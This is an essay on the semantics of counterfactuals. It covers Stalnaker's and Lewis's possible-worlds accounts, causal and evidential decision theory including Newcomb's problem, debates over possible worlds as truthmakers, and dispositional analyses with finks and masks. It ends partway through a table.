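# Grounding counterfactuals in dispositions instead of possible worlds, and what follows for decision theory

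## What is a counterfactual, and how do possible worlds give it a truth value?

A counterfactual conditional, or counterfactual, is a sentence of the form "if A were the case, B would be the case" or "if A had been the case, B would have been the case". The philosopher David Lewis opened a 1973 book on the subject with the example "if kangaroos had no tails, they would topple over", which Arregui (2025) notes in *Counterfactuals* is still considered the prototype. Logicians write a counterfactual as A □→ B, where A is the antecedent and B the consequent.

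People use counterfactuals when they assign blame or weigh up a plan, and philosophers have used them to build theories of causation, knowledge, free action and harm. Yet it is hard to say what makes a counterfactual true, since we can't observe the unrealized situation it describes. Since about 1970, the standard answer has appealed to possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. Rival accounts appeal only to the actual world, either to what the things in it are disposed to do or to its laws, chances or causal structure. The dispute matters to decision theory, the study of rational choice, because one leading version ranks acts by what would happen if the agent performed them.

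The name "counterfactual" is slightly misleading, because the antecedent need not be false. A doctor who says that Jones would have exactly these symptoms if he had taken arsenic may well be arguing that he took it. Counterfactuals contrast with "indicative" conditionals, which concern how things actually are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) illustrates the difference with a well-known pair. The indicative "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" is true, given that somebody killed him, but the counterfactual "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have" is false unless a second assassin was waiting.

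### Why the material conditional will not do

Suppose a lamp lights when someone presses its switch, unless a fault makes its circuit breaker trip instead. At noon, the lamp's owner doesn't press the switch. Is it true that the lamp would have lit if the owner had pressed it?

The material conditional of textbook logic is false when A is true and B is false, and true in every other case. It gives the wrong sort of answer here. The owner did not press the switch, so the antecedent is false, and that alone makes the material conditional true. For the same reason, it would be true that the lamp would have stayed dark, or that anything else would have happened. Stalnaker (1968), in *A Theory of Conditionals*, raised this objection even for indicative conditionals. He imagined an opinion survey with the item "If the Chinese enter the Vietnam conflict, the United States will use nuclear weapons".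 Being sure that the Chinese will stay out is not a reason to answer "true".

One repair is to demand more of the conditional, so that A must necessitate B. Logicians call this a strict conditional. But if A necessitates B, then A together with anything else necessitates B too, and counterfactuals don't seem to behave like that. A certain match would light if someone struck it. If it had soaked in water overnight and someone struck it, it would not. (Some philosophers and linguists still defend the strict conditional, and explain such pairs by a shift of context between the first sentence and the second.)

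The match also illustrates a problem that Nelson Goodman raised in 1947. Striking a match lights it only if there is oxygen, the match head is dry, there isn't much wind, and so on. Someone who says the match would have lit is holding these facts fixed, but they can't be holding every fact fixed, because one of the facts is that the match did not light. Goodman suggested keeping only the facts that are "cotenable" with the striking, but he saw that he could explain "cotenable" only by saying which facts would still have held if someone had struck the match. That is another counterfactual, so the explanation is circular. Any theory of counterfactuals has to specify which facts stay fixed.

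### Stalnaker's and Lewis's truth conditions

Stalnaker first asked how people come to believe a conditional. Building on a remark by Frank Ramsey, he proposed hypothetically adding the antecedent to your stock of beliefs, making whatever adjustments consistency requires, and checking whether you then believe the consequent. He turned this test for belief into an account of truth by replacing the stock of beliefs with a possible world. A □→ B is true if B is true in the world where A is true and everything else differs as little as possible from our world.

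More formally, he used a selection function f, which takes an antecedent A and a world w and returns a single world f(A, w). The conditional is true at w when B is true at f(A, w). The function has to meet four conditions:

- A is true at f(A, w).
- f(A, w) is the "absurd world", where every sentence is true, only if A is impossible relative to w.
- If A is already true at w, then f(A, w) is w itself.
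- If the world selected for A is one where A′ holds, and the world selected for A′ is one where A holds, the two selected worlds are the same.

The last two conditions ensure that the selections fit a single ordering of worlds by resemblance to w, with w first. They don't specify the ordering. Stalnaker thought context determines it, much as context determines who "everyone" includes in "everyone has arrived".

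Lewis wanted to do without the assumption of one closest world. His truth condition has two clauses. A □→ B is true if and only if either

1. there is no accessible world where A is true, or
2. some accessible world where A and B are both true is closer to the actual world than any accessible world where A is true and B is false.

"Accessible" means possible in whatever sense is relevant, and "closer" means more similar overall. Under the first clause, a counterfactual with an impossible antecedent is true whatever its consequent. The second clause looks roundabout because there may be no closest A-worlds. Suppose the lamp is 40 centimetres tall and the antecedent is that it is taller. A world where it is 41 centimetres tall is further off than one where it is 40.5, which is further off than one where it is 40.25, and so on without end. When there are closest A-worlds, the rule simplifies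 so that A □→ B is true when B holds at all of them.

Both theories treat the soaked match in the same way. In the closest worlds where someone strikes it, it is dry. The worlds where someone strikes it while it is wet are further away, and in those it fails to light. Chaining counterfactuals can fail for a similar reason. Stalnaker's example is J. Edgar Hoover, the fiercely patriotic head of the FBI. If Hoover had been born a Russian, he would have been a communist, and if he had been a communist, he would have been a traitor. It doesn't follow that he would have been a traitor if he had been born a Russian, because the second premise concerns nearby worlds where Hoover is an American communist, and the conclusion concerns more distant ones where he is born a Russian.

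Lewis's and Stalnaker's theories differ when several worlds tie for closest. Imagine a fair coin that nobody tosses. Among the closest worlds where someone tosses it, some have it landing heads and some tails. By Lewis's rule, it is false that it would have landed heads and also false that it would have landed tails. On Stalnaker's semantics, one of the two has to hold at the selected world, so denying "it would have landed heads" amounts to asserting "it would have landed tails". But nothing seems to single out one world. Edgington (2008) points out in *Counterfactuals* that there is never a unique closest world where a false antecedent holds, if only because a hand can strike a match in so many slightly different ways. To handle this, Stalnaker considers every admissible choice of world. A counterfactual is true if it is true on all of them, false if it is false on all of them, and indeterminate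 otherwise. Edgington objects that this leaves vast numbers of ordinary counterfactuals indeterminate. She holds that counterfactuals have no truth conditions and that speakers merely judge how likely the consequent is, or was, on the supposition of the antecedent.

### Which worlds are closest

So far this account has relied on "similar" without explaining it much. Lewis thought some vagueness was welcome, since counterfactuals are vague too. If Caesar had been in command in Korea, would he have used the atom bomb or catapults? Either answer can be acceptable, depending on the conversation. But in 1975 Kit Fine published a counterexample to using the ordinary notion of similarity. If President Nixon had pressed the nuclear button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust. But if no holocaust ever takes place in the actual world, a world where Nixon presses the button and a wire happens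 to fail looks far more like ours than a world in ruins does, so the ordinary notion makes the counterfactual false.

In reply, Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, denied that snap judgements of similarity are the right ones to use. He started from counterfactuals whose truth value is clear and asked which ranking of worlds would deliver it. The ranking must normally hold the past fixed. In a story Lewis borrowed, Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday, and if Jim asked Jack for help today, Jack would refuse. One can also argue that Jim is proud and would never ask after a quarrel, so if he asked, there would have to have been no quarrel, and Jack would help. Lewis called a conditional on which the past would be different a backtracking counterfactual. He allowed that some contexts favour such readings, but set them aside as departures from the standard one.

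The fixed past is awkward to combine with determinism. Lewis calls a system of laws deterministic if any two worlds that both conform to it perfectly are either exactly alike throughout all time or not exactly alike through any stretch of time. Such worlds can't share a history and then part. If our laws are like this, a world where the owner presses the switch at noon must either break our laws somewhere or differ from ours all the way back. Lewis's ranking accepts a slight breach of law in exchange for a shared past:

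1. It matters most to avoid big, widespread and varied violations of law.
2. Next, to maximise the region of space and time in which the worlds match exactly in particular fact.
3. Next, to avoid even small, localised violations of law.
4. It matters little or not at all to secure approximate similarity of particular fact, even in things people care about greatly.

A violation of the small sort is what Lewis calls a small miracle. The word can mislead. Nothing in the other world breaks that world's own laws, which would be impossible, since a law has no exceptions where it is a law. An event there merely fails to conform to the laws of ours. (Small miracles become harder to accept when the antecedent is an agent's own choice.)

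### The lamp under Lewis's rule

Suppose that the laws are deterministic and the breaker works. We then compare the worlds where the owner presses the switch, as Lewis did in his Nixon example.

In the first candidate, everything matches the actual world exactly until just before noon. Then a few extra neurons fire in the owner's brain, contrary to our laws of nature. The owner presses the switch, current flows by the ordinary laws, and the lamp lights. The divergence has to come slightly before noon so that the hand has time to reach the switch.

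A world with no miracles does better on the third criterion, avoiding small miracles. But by the definition of determinism, it does not match ours exactly over any stretch of time, even a remote one, and exact match ranks higher.

In another possible world, the owner presses the switch and a second small miracle stops the current, so the lamp stays dark, as it actually did. This is the counterpart of Fine's failing wire. This world matches the actual one only approximately, even though it looks closer, because pressing the switch leaves a fingerprint, a puzzled owner, and light reflected from the moving hand and travelling out of the window. Since the second miracle doesn't produce an exact match, this world counts as less close than the one where the lamp lights. An exact match would require removing the fingerprint, the memory, the scattered light and every other trace. That would take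 many violations of different kinds, which together make up a big miracle, so such a world fails on the first criterion.

The worlds closest to the actual one are the first candidate and those that differ from it only in how the owner's hand moves. The lamp lights in all of them, so it is true that the lamp would have lit.

If the breaker is faulty again, the ranking is unchanged, but the actual past now contains the fault, and so do the closest worlds, because they match that past exactly. In those worlds a few neurons fire, the owner presses the switch, the breaker trips, and the lamp stays dark. The worlds where the lamp lights are all further away. In some of them, a second small miracle holds the breaker closed. In others, a single small miracle last Tuesday gave an electrician the idea of replacing the breaker, which involves no greater violation of law but loses several days of exact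 match. The original counterfactual is therefore false, and it is true instead that the lamp would have stayed dark.

The criteria for ranking worlds don't refer to the direction of time, yet worlds that keep the actual past plainly rank higher. Lewis attributes this asymmetry to the fact that, in worlds like ours, a single event leaves many separate traces. A world can depart from the actual course of events through one small miracle, but it would need a huge number to rejoin that course exactly. He thought the asymmetry would vanish in a world containing a single atom.

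The ranking's fourth criterion, which gives little or no weight to similarity in particular facts, has a known problem. Someone declines to bet on a coin toss, and the coin then lands heads. "If you had bet on heads, you would have won" sounds true, but only if the coin would still have landed heads. The toss comes after the moment of divergence, so its actual result is a particular fact that should count for little or nothing. Lewis reported the case, which is due to Sidney Morgenbesser, and said he would like to know why different examples give different results.

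### Dispositions, models and truthmakers

The sound lamp and the faulty one have the same visible history, with the switch untouched and the bulb dark. They differ in how the breaker would behave if someone pressed the switch, which is a difference in disposition. A disposition is a property characterized by a certain manifestation, often in response to a certain stimulus. Fragility is the usual example, with breaking as its manifestation and a knock as its stimulus. A glass can be fragile without ever breaking. Likewise, the faulty breaker is disposed to trip when someone presses the switch, even if nobody ever does.

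The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a simple analysis of dispositions in terms of counterfactuals, on which an object is disposed to do M in condition C if and only if it would do M if C obtained. Most philosophers now think this is too simple, though they grant that there is a tight connection to explain. The explanation could also run from the disposition to the counterfactual. Dispositions even appear in the worlds account itself, as an example of Stalnaker's shows. A man wonders what would have happened if he had asked his boss for a raise yesterday. Stalnaker says the man is thinking of a world with the same history up to yesterday and "the same boss with the same dispositions and habits". He can gather evidence about that world by asking the boss's secretary what mood the boss was in.

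The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Possible Worlds* (2013) sorts the leading accounts of what these worlds are into three. Lewis, a concretist, held that other worlds are universes as real as ours, with no spatial or temporal connection to it, and that "actual" just refers to the speaker's own world. Abstractionists such as Alvin Plantinga hold that there is only one concrete universe and that a possible world is an abstract object, something like a complete way for things to be. David Armstrong's combinatorialism treats worlds as rearrangements of the elements of the actual one. The truth conditions above do not depend on which account is right. Lewis himself remarked that readers who preferred abstract substitutes, or "ersatz" worlds, could use them without harm to his argument.

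That neutrality suggests a distinction between a semantic model and a truthmaker. A model is used to work out which sentences are true and which follow from which, while a truthmaker is whatever in reality makes a sentence true. A tide table, for example, gives the correct time of high water, but the moon causes the tide. Kalhat, in *Primitive Modality and Possible Worlds*, draws a similar line between the semantic question of what claims about possibility and necessity mean and the metaphysical question of what makes them true, and rejects worlds as an answer to either. In 1968, Stalnaker used worlds freely but still located the source of truth elsewhere. He held that inductive relations and causal connections make counterfactuals true or false by fixing how possible worlds are related to one another.

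A philosopher could therefore accept Lewis's verdicts on the lamp but deny that other worlds help explain why they are correct. Dispositionalists take this position, and Jacobs (2009) argues in *A powers theory of modality* that worlds of either sort are irrelevant to the truthmakers. Giannini defines dispositionalism in *New Powers for Dispositionalism* as the view that the dispositional properties of actual things ground all truths about what is possible or necessary.

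### Expected utility and Newcomb's problem

Decision theorists usually evaluate an act by its expected utility. The agent lists the states that might obtain, puts a value on the outcome of the act in each, and averages these values, weighting each one by a probability. The disputed point is which probability to use. In a letter of May 1972, which appeared in print as *Letter to David Lewis*, Stalnaker (1980) suggested the probability of a counterfactual, and Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, developed the proposal. With a for an act and s for a state, the formula is

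U(a) = Σ P(a □→ s) V(a, s)

where the sum runs over all the states, P is the agent's degree of belief, and V(a, s) is the value of doing a with s obtaining. Suppose the lamp's owner values light at 10 and the effort of pressing the switch at −1, and gives the breaker a 10 per cent chance of being faulty. Then the probability that the lamp would light is 0.9, and pressing has a utility of 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × (−1) = 8. Leaving the switch alone has a utility of 0.

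This is the original form of causal decision theory (CDT), which ranks acts by what they would bring about. Evidential decision theory (EDT) replaces P(a □→ s) with P(s | a), the probability of the state conditional on the act, so it ranks acts by the value of the outcomes they are evidence for. The two agree about the lamp, but they differ when an act is evidence of something it does not cause. Yudkowsky's *Causal decision theories* describes a parasite that makes people fonder of petting cats. Of those who pet a certain kitten, 20 per cent carry the parasite, against 10 per cent of those who don't, and the kitten itself is free of it. Petting the kitten is evidence that one has the parasite but does no harm. Under EDT that evidence can be reason enough not to pet the kitten, but under CDT it is not a reason to avoid petting it.

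The formula assumes that for each act there is some outcome that would result from it, which Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, calls counterfactual determinacy. Suppose someone offers a bet on a fair coin that costs $100 and pays $1 for heads. If Lewis is right about ties, "I would lose $99 if I took the bet" and "I would lose $100 if I took the bet" are both false. An agent who knows this gives each a probability of zero, so the bet has a utility of zero and looks as good as declining. Lewis avoided this problem by summing over what he called dependency hypotheses, each of which fully specifies how the things the agent cares about depend on the available acts. These hypotheses only need to specify what the chances would be. Gallow shows that, given modest further assumptions, the two formulas give the same results when counterfactual determinacy holds.

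The physicist William Newcomb devised the case that made the division between CDT and EDT famous, and Nozick (1969) first published it in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take either the opaque box alone or both. The agent knows that a highly reliable predictor has already forecast this choice, putting $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and leaving it empty if it predicted that the agent would take both.

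| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, whichever choice the agent makes, and value is measured in dollars, then under EDT taking one box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. Taking one box is therefore the better choice under EDT, as it would be with any predictor that is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time.

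CDT uses the probability that the opaque box would be full if the agent took one box, and the probability that it would be full if the agent took both. Lewis's ranking makes these equal, because the closest worlds where the agent chooses differently match the actual one until just before the choice, and so contain the same forecast and the same contents. If p is the agent's probability that the box is full, one box is worth $1,000,000 × p and both boxes are worth $1,000 more, whatever p is. Under CDT, then, the agent should take both. This result depends on excluding backtracking. Someone who reasoned "if I were to take only one box, the predictor would have to have foreseen it" would use the same formula with different probabilities.

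Defenders of one-boxing point out that agents who take one box generally end up richer. Causal decision theorists reply that Newcomb's problem is unusual and rewards irrationality, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*. Stalnaker thought that only an ostrich would do something merely because it is a sign of good fortune. He added that an agent who has just taken both boxes should be willing to bet that the million is not there, but should not regret the choice, since choosing otherwise would have changed the fair odds on that bet but not the contents of the box.

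## Why doubt that possible worlds are what make counterfactuals true?

Most published arguments against worlds as truthmakers concern simple possibility, as in "Humphrey might have won the election", but they carry over to counterfactuals. Under Lewis's theory, "the lamp could have lit" is true because the lamp lights in some world, and "the lamp would have lit if the owner had pressed the switch" is true because it lights in the closest worlds where the owner presses the switch. If events in other worlds are irrelevant to the first claim, it is hard to see how they could be relevant to the second. Philosophers call both kinds of claim modal.

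### Why a Humean looks beyond the actual world

Lewis appealed to other possible worlds because he accepted the doctrine, which goes back to David Hume, that there are no necessary connections between distinct existences. Jacobs calls this doctrine Independence and compares the world at one instant to a mosaic in which each point has some colour, and no point's colour entails anything about another point. In the most widely accepted version of the view, only relations of space and time connect the points, and every other truth about the world, including truths about laws and causes, depends on how the coloured points are arranged.

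The state of the breaker just before noon is distinct from the lighting of the lamp at noon. If Independence holds, the first can't guarantee the second, even if someone presses the switch. So the breaker's own nature doesn't make it true that the lamp would have lit, and neither does the lighting, which never happened. A Humean who still thinks there is a truth about the untouched switch has to find something else to make it true. Vetter, in *Recent Work*, describes this as outsourcing modality to other possible worlds. Lewis used a principle of recombination to ensure that there were enough of them. It says roughly that anything can exist alongside anything else, or without it, which restates Independence as a claim about which worlds there are.

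The actual world still helps determine which counterfactuals are true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Lewis*, Lewis tried to locate counterfactual dependence and dispositions within the actual mosaic, along with laws and chances. This is compatible with his appeal to other worlds. The same worlds exist whether the breaker is sound or faulty, but its actual condition helps determine which of them are close. The actual world therefore provides the ranking, but the lamp lights in other worlds, and critics object to making the counterfactual's truth depend on what happens there.

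One reply is to deny Independence. A dispositionalist thinks that negative charge is by its nature a power to repel other negative charges, so a particle's charge does entail something about what would happen nearby. Someone who believes this need not look elsewhere for what makes counterfactuals true. Roca-Royes (2018), in *Genuine Modal Realism, the Humean thesis and advanced modalizing*, argues that even Lewis could not keep Independence intact, because he held that the plurality of worlds is necessarily the way it is, which implies necessary connections of the sort he rejected. If that is right, Lewis's theory loses part of its motivation, though it could still be true.

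### Humphrey and his counterpart

Hubert Humphrey lost the 1968 US presidential election, but he might have won. In Lewis's theory, nobody inhabits more than one world, so the man who wins in another world is a counterpart of Humphrey rather than Humphrey himself. A counterpart is someone in another world who resembles him closely enough in the relevant respects. In this theory, Humphrey is a possible winner in the sense that he has a counterpart who wins.

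Saul Kripke objected that Humphrey "could not care less" whether someone else, however similar, won in another world. Alvin Plantinga similarly asked how the possibility of a foolish person a lot like Socrates shows that Socrates himself could have been unwise. Merricks (2003), in *The End of Counterpart Theory*, sums up the charge as being that counterpart theory changes the subject.

Lewis replied that Humphrey himself has the modal property, because he might have won by having a counterpart who wins. As for what Humphrey cares about, Sider (2006), in *Beyond the Humphrey Objection*, points out that a reasonable person can care about a property under one description and not under another, provided it isn't obvious that both descriptions pick out the same property. Merricks rejects counterpart theory but offers its defenders a good comparison with a parched man, who might say that he wants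 water and has no interest in H2O.

This answers most of the objection about caring. De, in *On the Humphrey Objection to Modal Realism*, warns that the same defence would protect any analysis, even one of happiness in terms of dancing fairies, but doesn't give people's attitudes much weight either. Kalhat thinks Kripke's wording put the psychology first when it should come second. On this view, Humphrey is indifferent to the counterpart because the counterpart has nothing to do with whether Humphrey might have won.

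The remaining complaint is that the account involves a second person at all. Defenders of Lewis say that the claim is still about Humphrey, because you have to mention him to pick out his counterparts. Kalhat answers that you also have to mention Humphrey to say that his favourite animal faces extinction, yet that claim is about the animal. De turns the complaint into a requirement, Relevance, under which an analysis must explain "a has P" only by what "a" and "P" refer to. De thinks a believer in concrete worlds has one promising way to meet it, which is to say that Humphrey is the sum of all his counterparts. The counterpart who wins would then be part of him. Lewis argued against this view at length.

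A different defence starts from how people ordinarily judge what they can do. In *Alethic modalities, temporal modalities, and representation*, Benovsky imagines a double, Jerry, who has the same build, strength and climbing skill as him and has just climbed Everest. Benovsky would take this as good news, since if Jerry did it, Benovsky could too. On this defence, what happens to a person's counterpart likewise represents what could happen to that person, because the two are so similar.

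Jacobs accepts that cases like this provide evidence, but draws the opposite conclusion. If he learned that a man very much like him drives a truck, he would have evidence that he could drive one. The other man's driving is relevant, whichever world he lives in, because the two share the same height, eyesight and strength, and people like that can drive trucks. Similarly, if a second lamp of the same make lights when someone presses its switch, that is evidence about the first lamp, but only because the two have the same circuit. This suggests that the circuit makes the counterfactual about the first lamp true, and that the second lamp only gives us evidence for it.

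I find no way for a Humean to accept that last step.

If Independence is true, having the same circuit entails nothing about what would happen if someone pressed the switch, so the shared properties can't settle that by themselves. The two sides accept the same evidence but again disagree about Independence.

### Sets, stories and yawning cats

Few philosophers believe in Lewis's concrete worlds. Kalhat objects that these worlds are entities in roughly the sense that Mars is, and that philosophers, who do no experiments, should not add to scientists' list of what exists. Lewis claimed that his theory was economical because everyone already believes in one world and he only added more of the same kind. Kalhat replies that some of the added worlds contain dragons and gods, which are new kinds of thing.

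Abstract worlds avoid this problem but raise the question of how an abstract object could have any bearing on Humphrey. The usual answer is that it represents him as winning. Merricks tests that answer on Mark Heller's detailed theory, in which a world is a set of ordered pairs. The first member of each pair is a list of four numbers that locates a point in space and time, and the second is a set of numbers that stands for a property at that point. For example, {3, 48} might stand for negative charge.

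Heller holds that these sets represent things only because people interpret them that way. Merricks objects that what it is for the sun to possibly be a hair smaller would then depend partly on us, which is surely false. There would also be too few possibilities. A thousand years ago nobody could have interpreted a set as representing molecules made of atoms, and presumably there are possibilities nobody can entertain now.

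If the sets instead represent things by their structure, without our interpreting them, there are too many candidates. A code that uses 1 for a filled point and 0 for an empty one is no better than the reverse, and nothing makes either code the one that possibility consists in. Merricks also doubts that an uninterpreted set represents anything: "A set just sits there." For Merricks, identifying a person's being possibly forty feet tall with the existence of such a set is like identifying it with the yawning of a cat.

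Sider answers that structural fit connects modal words, such as "possible", to counterparts. English speakers accept some inferences about what is possible and reject others, and their judgements shift with context. Counterpart theory has the same pattern, so Sider holds that speakers are talking about counterparts even if they have never heard of them. If several constructions fit the pattern equally well, modal words are indeterminate between them, which Sider considers harmless.

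Jacobs argues that even if there were enough cats, yawning in enough different ways, to match the whole pattern of our modal talk, that talk still wouldn't be about cats. If nothing else matched it, we should conclude that our modal claims are mistaken.

Sider had already granted that fit alone is too easy to achieve, because set theory contains a structure to match any consistent pattern of use, so he requires more. His worlds are sets of sentences, much like stories in English, and a single rule covers all of them: a sentence is true at a world if and only if it belongs to that world. The cats aren't connected with English in this way.

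This is a good reason to prefer sentences to cats as an interpretation of modal words, but it doesn't do much to explain why anything is possible. Only consistent sets of sentences count as possible worlds, and Sider says the usual approach takes this kind of consistency as a primitive modal notion. Counterpart theory can then explain possibilities for Humphrey in particular in terms of more general ones, such as that someone of a certain description could win. But worlds can't explain the general possibilities, because which sets of sentences count as worlds already depends on them.

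### Does the objection reach every theory of worlds?

In Plantinga and Kripke's view, Humphrey himself, rather than a counterpart who resembles him, wins the election according to some other world. Jacobs argues that worlds of this sort are no better as truthmakers. If a book deep in the rain forest contained a story in which you drive trucks, you wouldn't conclude that the book is the reason you could have been a truck driver. The same is true if the story is an abstract object with no location.

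A defender might distinguish what is true of a world from what is true according to it. It is true of the world that it is abstract, which has nothing to do with Humphrey, but according to the world, he wins. Kalhat replies that a consistent novel could also represent Humphrey as winning, but his chance of winning did not consist in the novel's existence, and to think it did would be to confuse a representation with what it represents.

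Kalhat also argues that explaining necessity by possible worlds gets the order of explanation backwards. If Socrates is necessarily human, he is human in every world where he exists because he couldn't exist without being human. Starting from the worlds makes his being human look like an accident that recurs in each one. A claim can also hold everywhere in the actual world without being necessary, and Kalhat sees no reason why holding in further worlds should make it so. By the same reasoning, the lamp lights in the closest worlds because it would have lit.

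Lewis would have rejected the premise that modal facts are more basic than facts about worlds. He wanted to explain modal facts by non-modal facts about worlds, so anyone who accepts the premise has already denied his conclusion. The argument is a bigger problem for philosophers who think worlds are abstract objects, because they already rely on a basic notion of possibility to say which abstract objects count as worlds.

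De nevertheless holds that the Humphrey objection has no force against theories that treat worlds as abstract and leave modality unreduced, since these theories talk of worlds only as a tool. The disagreement is partly about how to interpret Plantinga. Kalhat counts him among those who explain modal facts by worlds, whereas Jacobs says that he isn't offering truthmakers and so escapes the argument.

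### Keeping worlds as a model

None of these critics rejects the logic. In Kripke's semantics for modal logic, as Kalhat describes it, a model consists of a set K, one member G of that set, and a relation R between members. K can be read as the set of all worlds, G as the actual world, and R as the relation that holds when one world is possible relative to another. But the mathematics requires only some objects and a relation, and Jacobs remarks that the objects could be coffee cups.

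The models are still useful. Early in the twentieth century, logicians had several competing systems of modal logic and no clear account of how they differed. One disputed principle was that whatever is actually true is necessarily possible. Kripke's models turn this into the question of whether R is symmetric, meaning that if one world is possible relative to another, the second is also possible relative to the first. Lewis's ranking can model counterfactuals in the same way, whatever the ranked items are.

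A model can even match every modal truth without making any of them true. De imagines an oracle who knows whether each modal sentence is true. "Humphrey might have won" is then true if and only if the oracle knows it, but the oracle's knowledge doesn't make the sentence true.

Vetter calls philosophers "new actualists" if they keep worlds as a formal device but look for the source of modal truth in the essences or dispositions of actual things. Whether dispositions can ground modal truth without help from worlds is a further dispute. Kalhat concedes less to worlds than Jacobs does, accepting them as a vivid way of speaking and a tool for modal logic, but not as an account of what ordinary modal sentences mean. Logicians can stipulate what their symbols mean, but an account of ordinary sentences has to fit the meanings English words already have.

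### What Lewis gets in return

Lewis defended his possible worlds by what they could explain. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Lewis (1941–2001)*, he wanted to analyse possibility and necessity in non-modal terms. "Possibly" becomes "in some world", "necessarily" becomes "in every world", and counterfactuals require only the addition of a ranking of worlds by similarity. He used the same worlds to analyse causation, belief and dispositions. Dispositionalists offer no such reduction. As Vetter says of the new actualists generally, they explain some modal notions in terms of others and locate them all in the actual world.

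How much this matters depends on whether modality needs reducing. De observes that if it doesn't, Lewis's argument is much weaker and theories with primitive modality look more attractive. Possible-worlds accounts have a separate advantage in their well-developed logic. Jacobs considers the lack of an equally developed alternative the most powerful objection to his own approach, and he tries to answer it with a semantics of powers.

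Jacobs says his argument is not a refutation, because no appeal to intuition is. That seems right in Lewis's case, since people talked about H2O for centuries without knowing it, and they might be talking about counterparts now. But chemists had independent evidence that water is H2O. Lewis has no comparable evidence for counterparts, so he has to rely on the usefulness of his theory.

The argument is stronger against the view that abstract worlds make counterfactuals true. That view avoids Lewis's extra universes, but it usually doesn't reduce possibility to anything else, so its supporters can't use such a reduction to justify the odd claim that Humphrey's prospects depend on an abstract object. They would lose little by keeping the worlds as a model and dropping the claim that they make counterfactuals true.

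## Can dispositions be more basic than the counterfactuals that go with them?

A dispositionalist explains why the lamp would have lit if someone had pressed its switch by citing the lamp's disposition to light when someone presses its switch. But if saying that the lamp has this disposition just means that it would light if someone pressed its switch, then the explanation is only that the lamp would have lit because it would have lit. Anthony, in *Dispositions and modals*, reports that for most of the later twentieth century, philosophers tacitly accepted this account of what disposition words mean.

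### From Carnap to the simple conditional analysis

In the 1930s Rudolf Carnap wanted to tie every meaningful term of science to observation. Dispositions were an awkward case, because one can watch sugar dissolve but can't observe its solubility while it sits in the bowl. Carnap first tried an explicit definition. With D for the disposition, T for the test and R for the response, it reads

D(x) ↔ (T(x) → R(x))

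The arrow is the material conditional, which is true whenever nobody carries out the test. Anthony's computer, which has never been in water, therefore counts as soluble. Carnap fell back on what he called a reduction sentence:

T(x) → (D(x) ↔ R(x))

Under a reduction sentence, a thing placed in water is soluble if and only if it dissolves. This gives the right answer for anything that undergoes the test and no answer for anything else. Such a sentence leaves open whether a lamp whose switch is never pressed is disposed to light, which is the sort of case where a counterfactual needs a truthmaker. Goodman, in *Counterfactuals and Dispositions*, complained that a reduction sentence doesn't define a term but introduces it as a primitive that nobody can then eliminate.

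Gilbert Ryle, Goodman and W. V. Quine replaced the material conditional with a counterfactual. The result is the simple analysis of dispositions mentioned earlier, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) calls the simple conditional analysis. For Quine, calling a lump of sugar soluble means that it would dissolve if it were in water.

Goodman did not think this was enough. A lawyer may be content to define the value of a house as the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller, but Goodman thought a philosopher should see this as restating the question. He wanted an analysis of counterfactuals too. Once Stalnaker and Lewis had supplied one, the explanation seemed complete, with possible worlds explaining counterfactuals and counterfactuals explaining dispositions.

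### Finks

C. B. Martin had a counterexample to the simple analysis by 1957, though he didn't publish it until 1994. In it, a dead wire is attached to a device, the "electro-fink", that detects when a conductor touches the wire and at once makes the wire live for as long as the contact lasts. If a conductor touched the wire now, current would flow, so the simple analysis counts the wire as live when it is dead. The device also has a reverse cycle, on which it makes a live wire dead the moment a conductor touches it, so current would not flow even though the wire is live. As Schrenk (2010) puts it in *Antidotes for Dispositional Essentialism*, the counterfactual is neither necessary nor sufficient for the disposition.

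In *Finkish Dispositions*, Lewis (1997) accepted the refutation and defended it against an objection about timing. Suppose that striking a fragile glass removes its fragility. If the removal takes a moment, the glass is still fragile when the blow lands, so it seems that it should break. If the removal is instantaneous, the example depends on an odd kind of causation, and perhaps we shouldn't trust our intuitions about it. The objector can also resist a version in which a device detects the coming blow and removes the fragility early. If we hold the actual past fixed and suppose a blow at noon, we don't also suppose the earlier warning signs that the device would need to detect.

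Lewis answered that many dispositions take time to manifest. For example, a live wire electrocutes someone only if enough current flows for long enough, and a fast circuit breaker can cut the current before then. The wire is disposed to electrocute the person when they touch it, but it loses that disposition before it can harm them.

Someone might also object that a dead wire with an electro-fink attached is really live, because the device must be taken into account. In reply, Lewis imagined a sorcerer who is fond of a certain fragile glass. The sorcerer has done nothing to the glass, but will instantly make it unbreakable if anyone strikes it. It is an exact internal duplicate of other glasses from the same production line. Lewis assumed that dispositions are intrinsic, in the sense that exact duplicates under the same laws of nature have the same dispositions. The other glasses are fragile,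 so this one is too, although it would not break if struck. Lewis also gave the example of Willie, a weakling and a pacifist with a very big brother. Anyone who bothers Willie will regret it, but the disposition responsible belongs to his brother.

### Masks and mimics

In finkish cases the object changes, but in others it keeps the same dispositions throughout and something outside it interferes. Mark Johnston described a fragile glass with packing that stops it from breaking. The glass is still fragile, but the packing masks its fragility, and "if someone struck the glass, it would break" is false. In his example of mimicry, an angel has resolved to shatter a sturdy gold chalice if anyone drops it. The chalice would shatter if dropped, but only because of the angel, and nobody would call it fragile.

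All of this can happen to the lamp. Suppose it has a fluorescent bulb, which takes a fraction of a second to light, and nobody presses the switch.

| What would happen if someone pressed the switch | Disposed to light? | Would it light? |
|---|---|---|
| A sensor cuts a sound wire inside the lamp (fink) | Yes | No |
| A sensor joins a broken wire inside the lamp (fink) | No | Yes |
| A sensor leaves the sound lamp alone but shuts off the mains (mask) | Yes | No |
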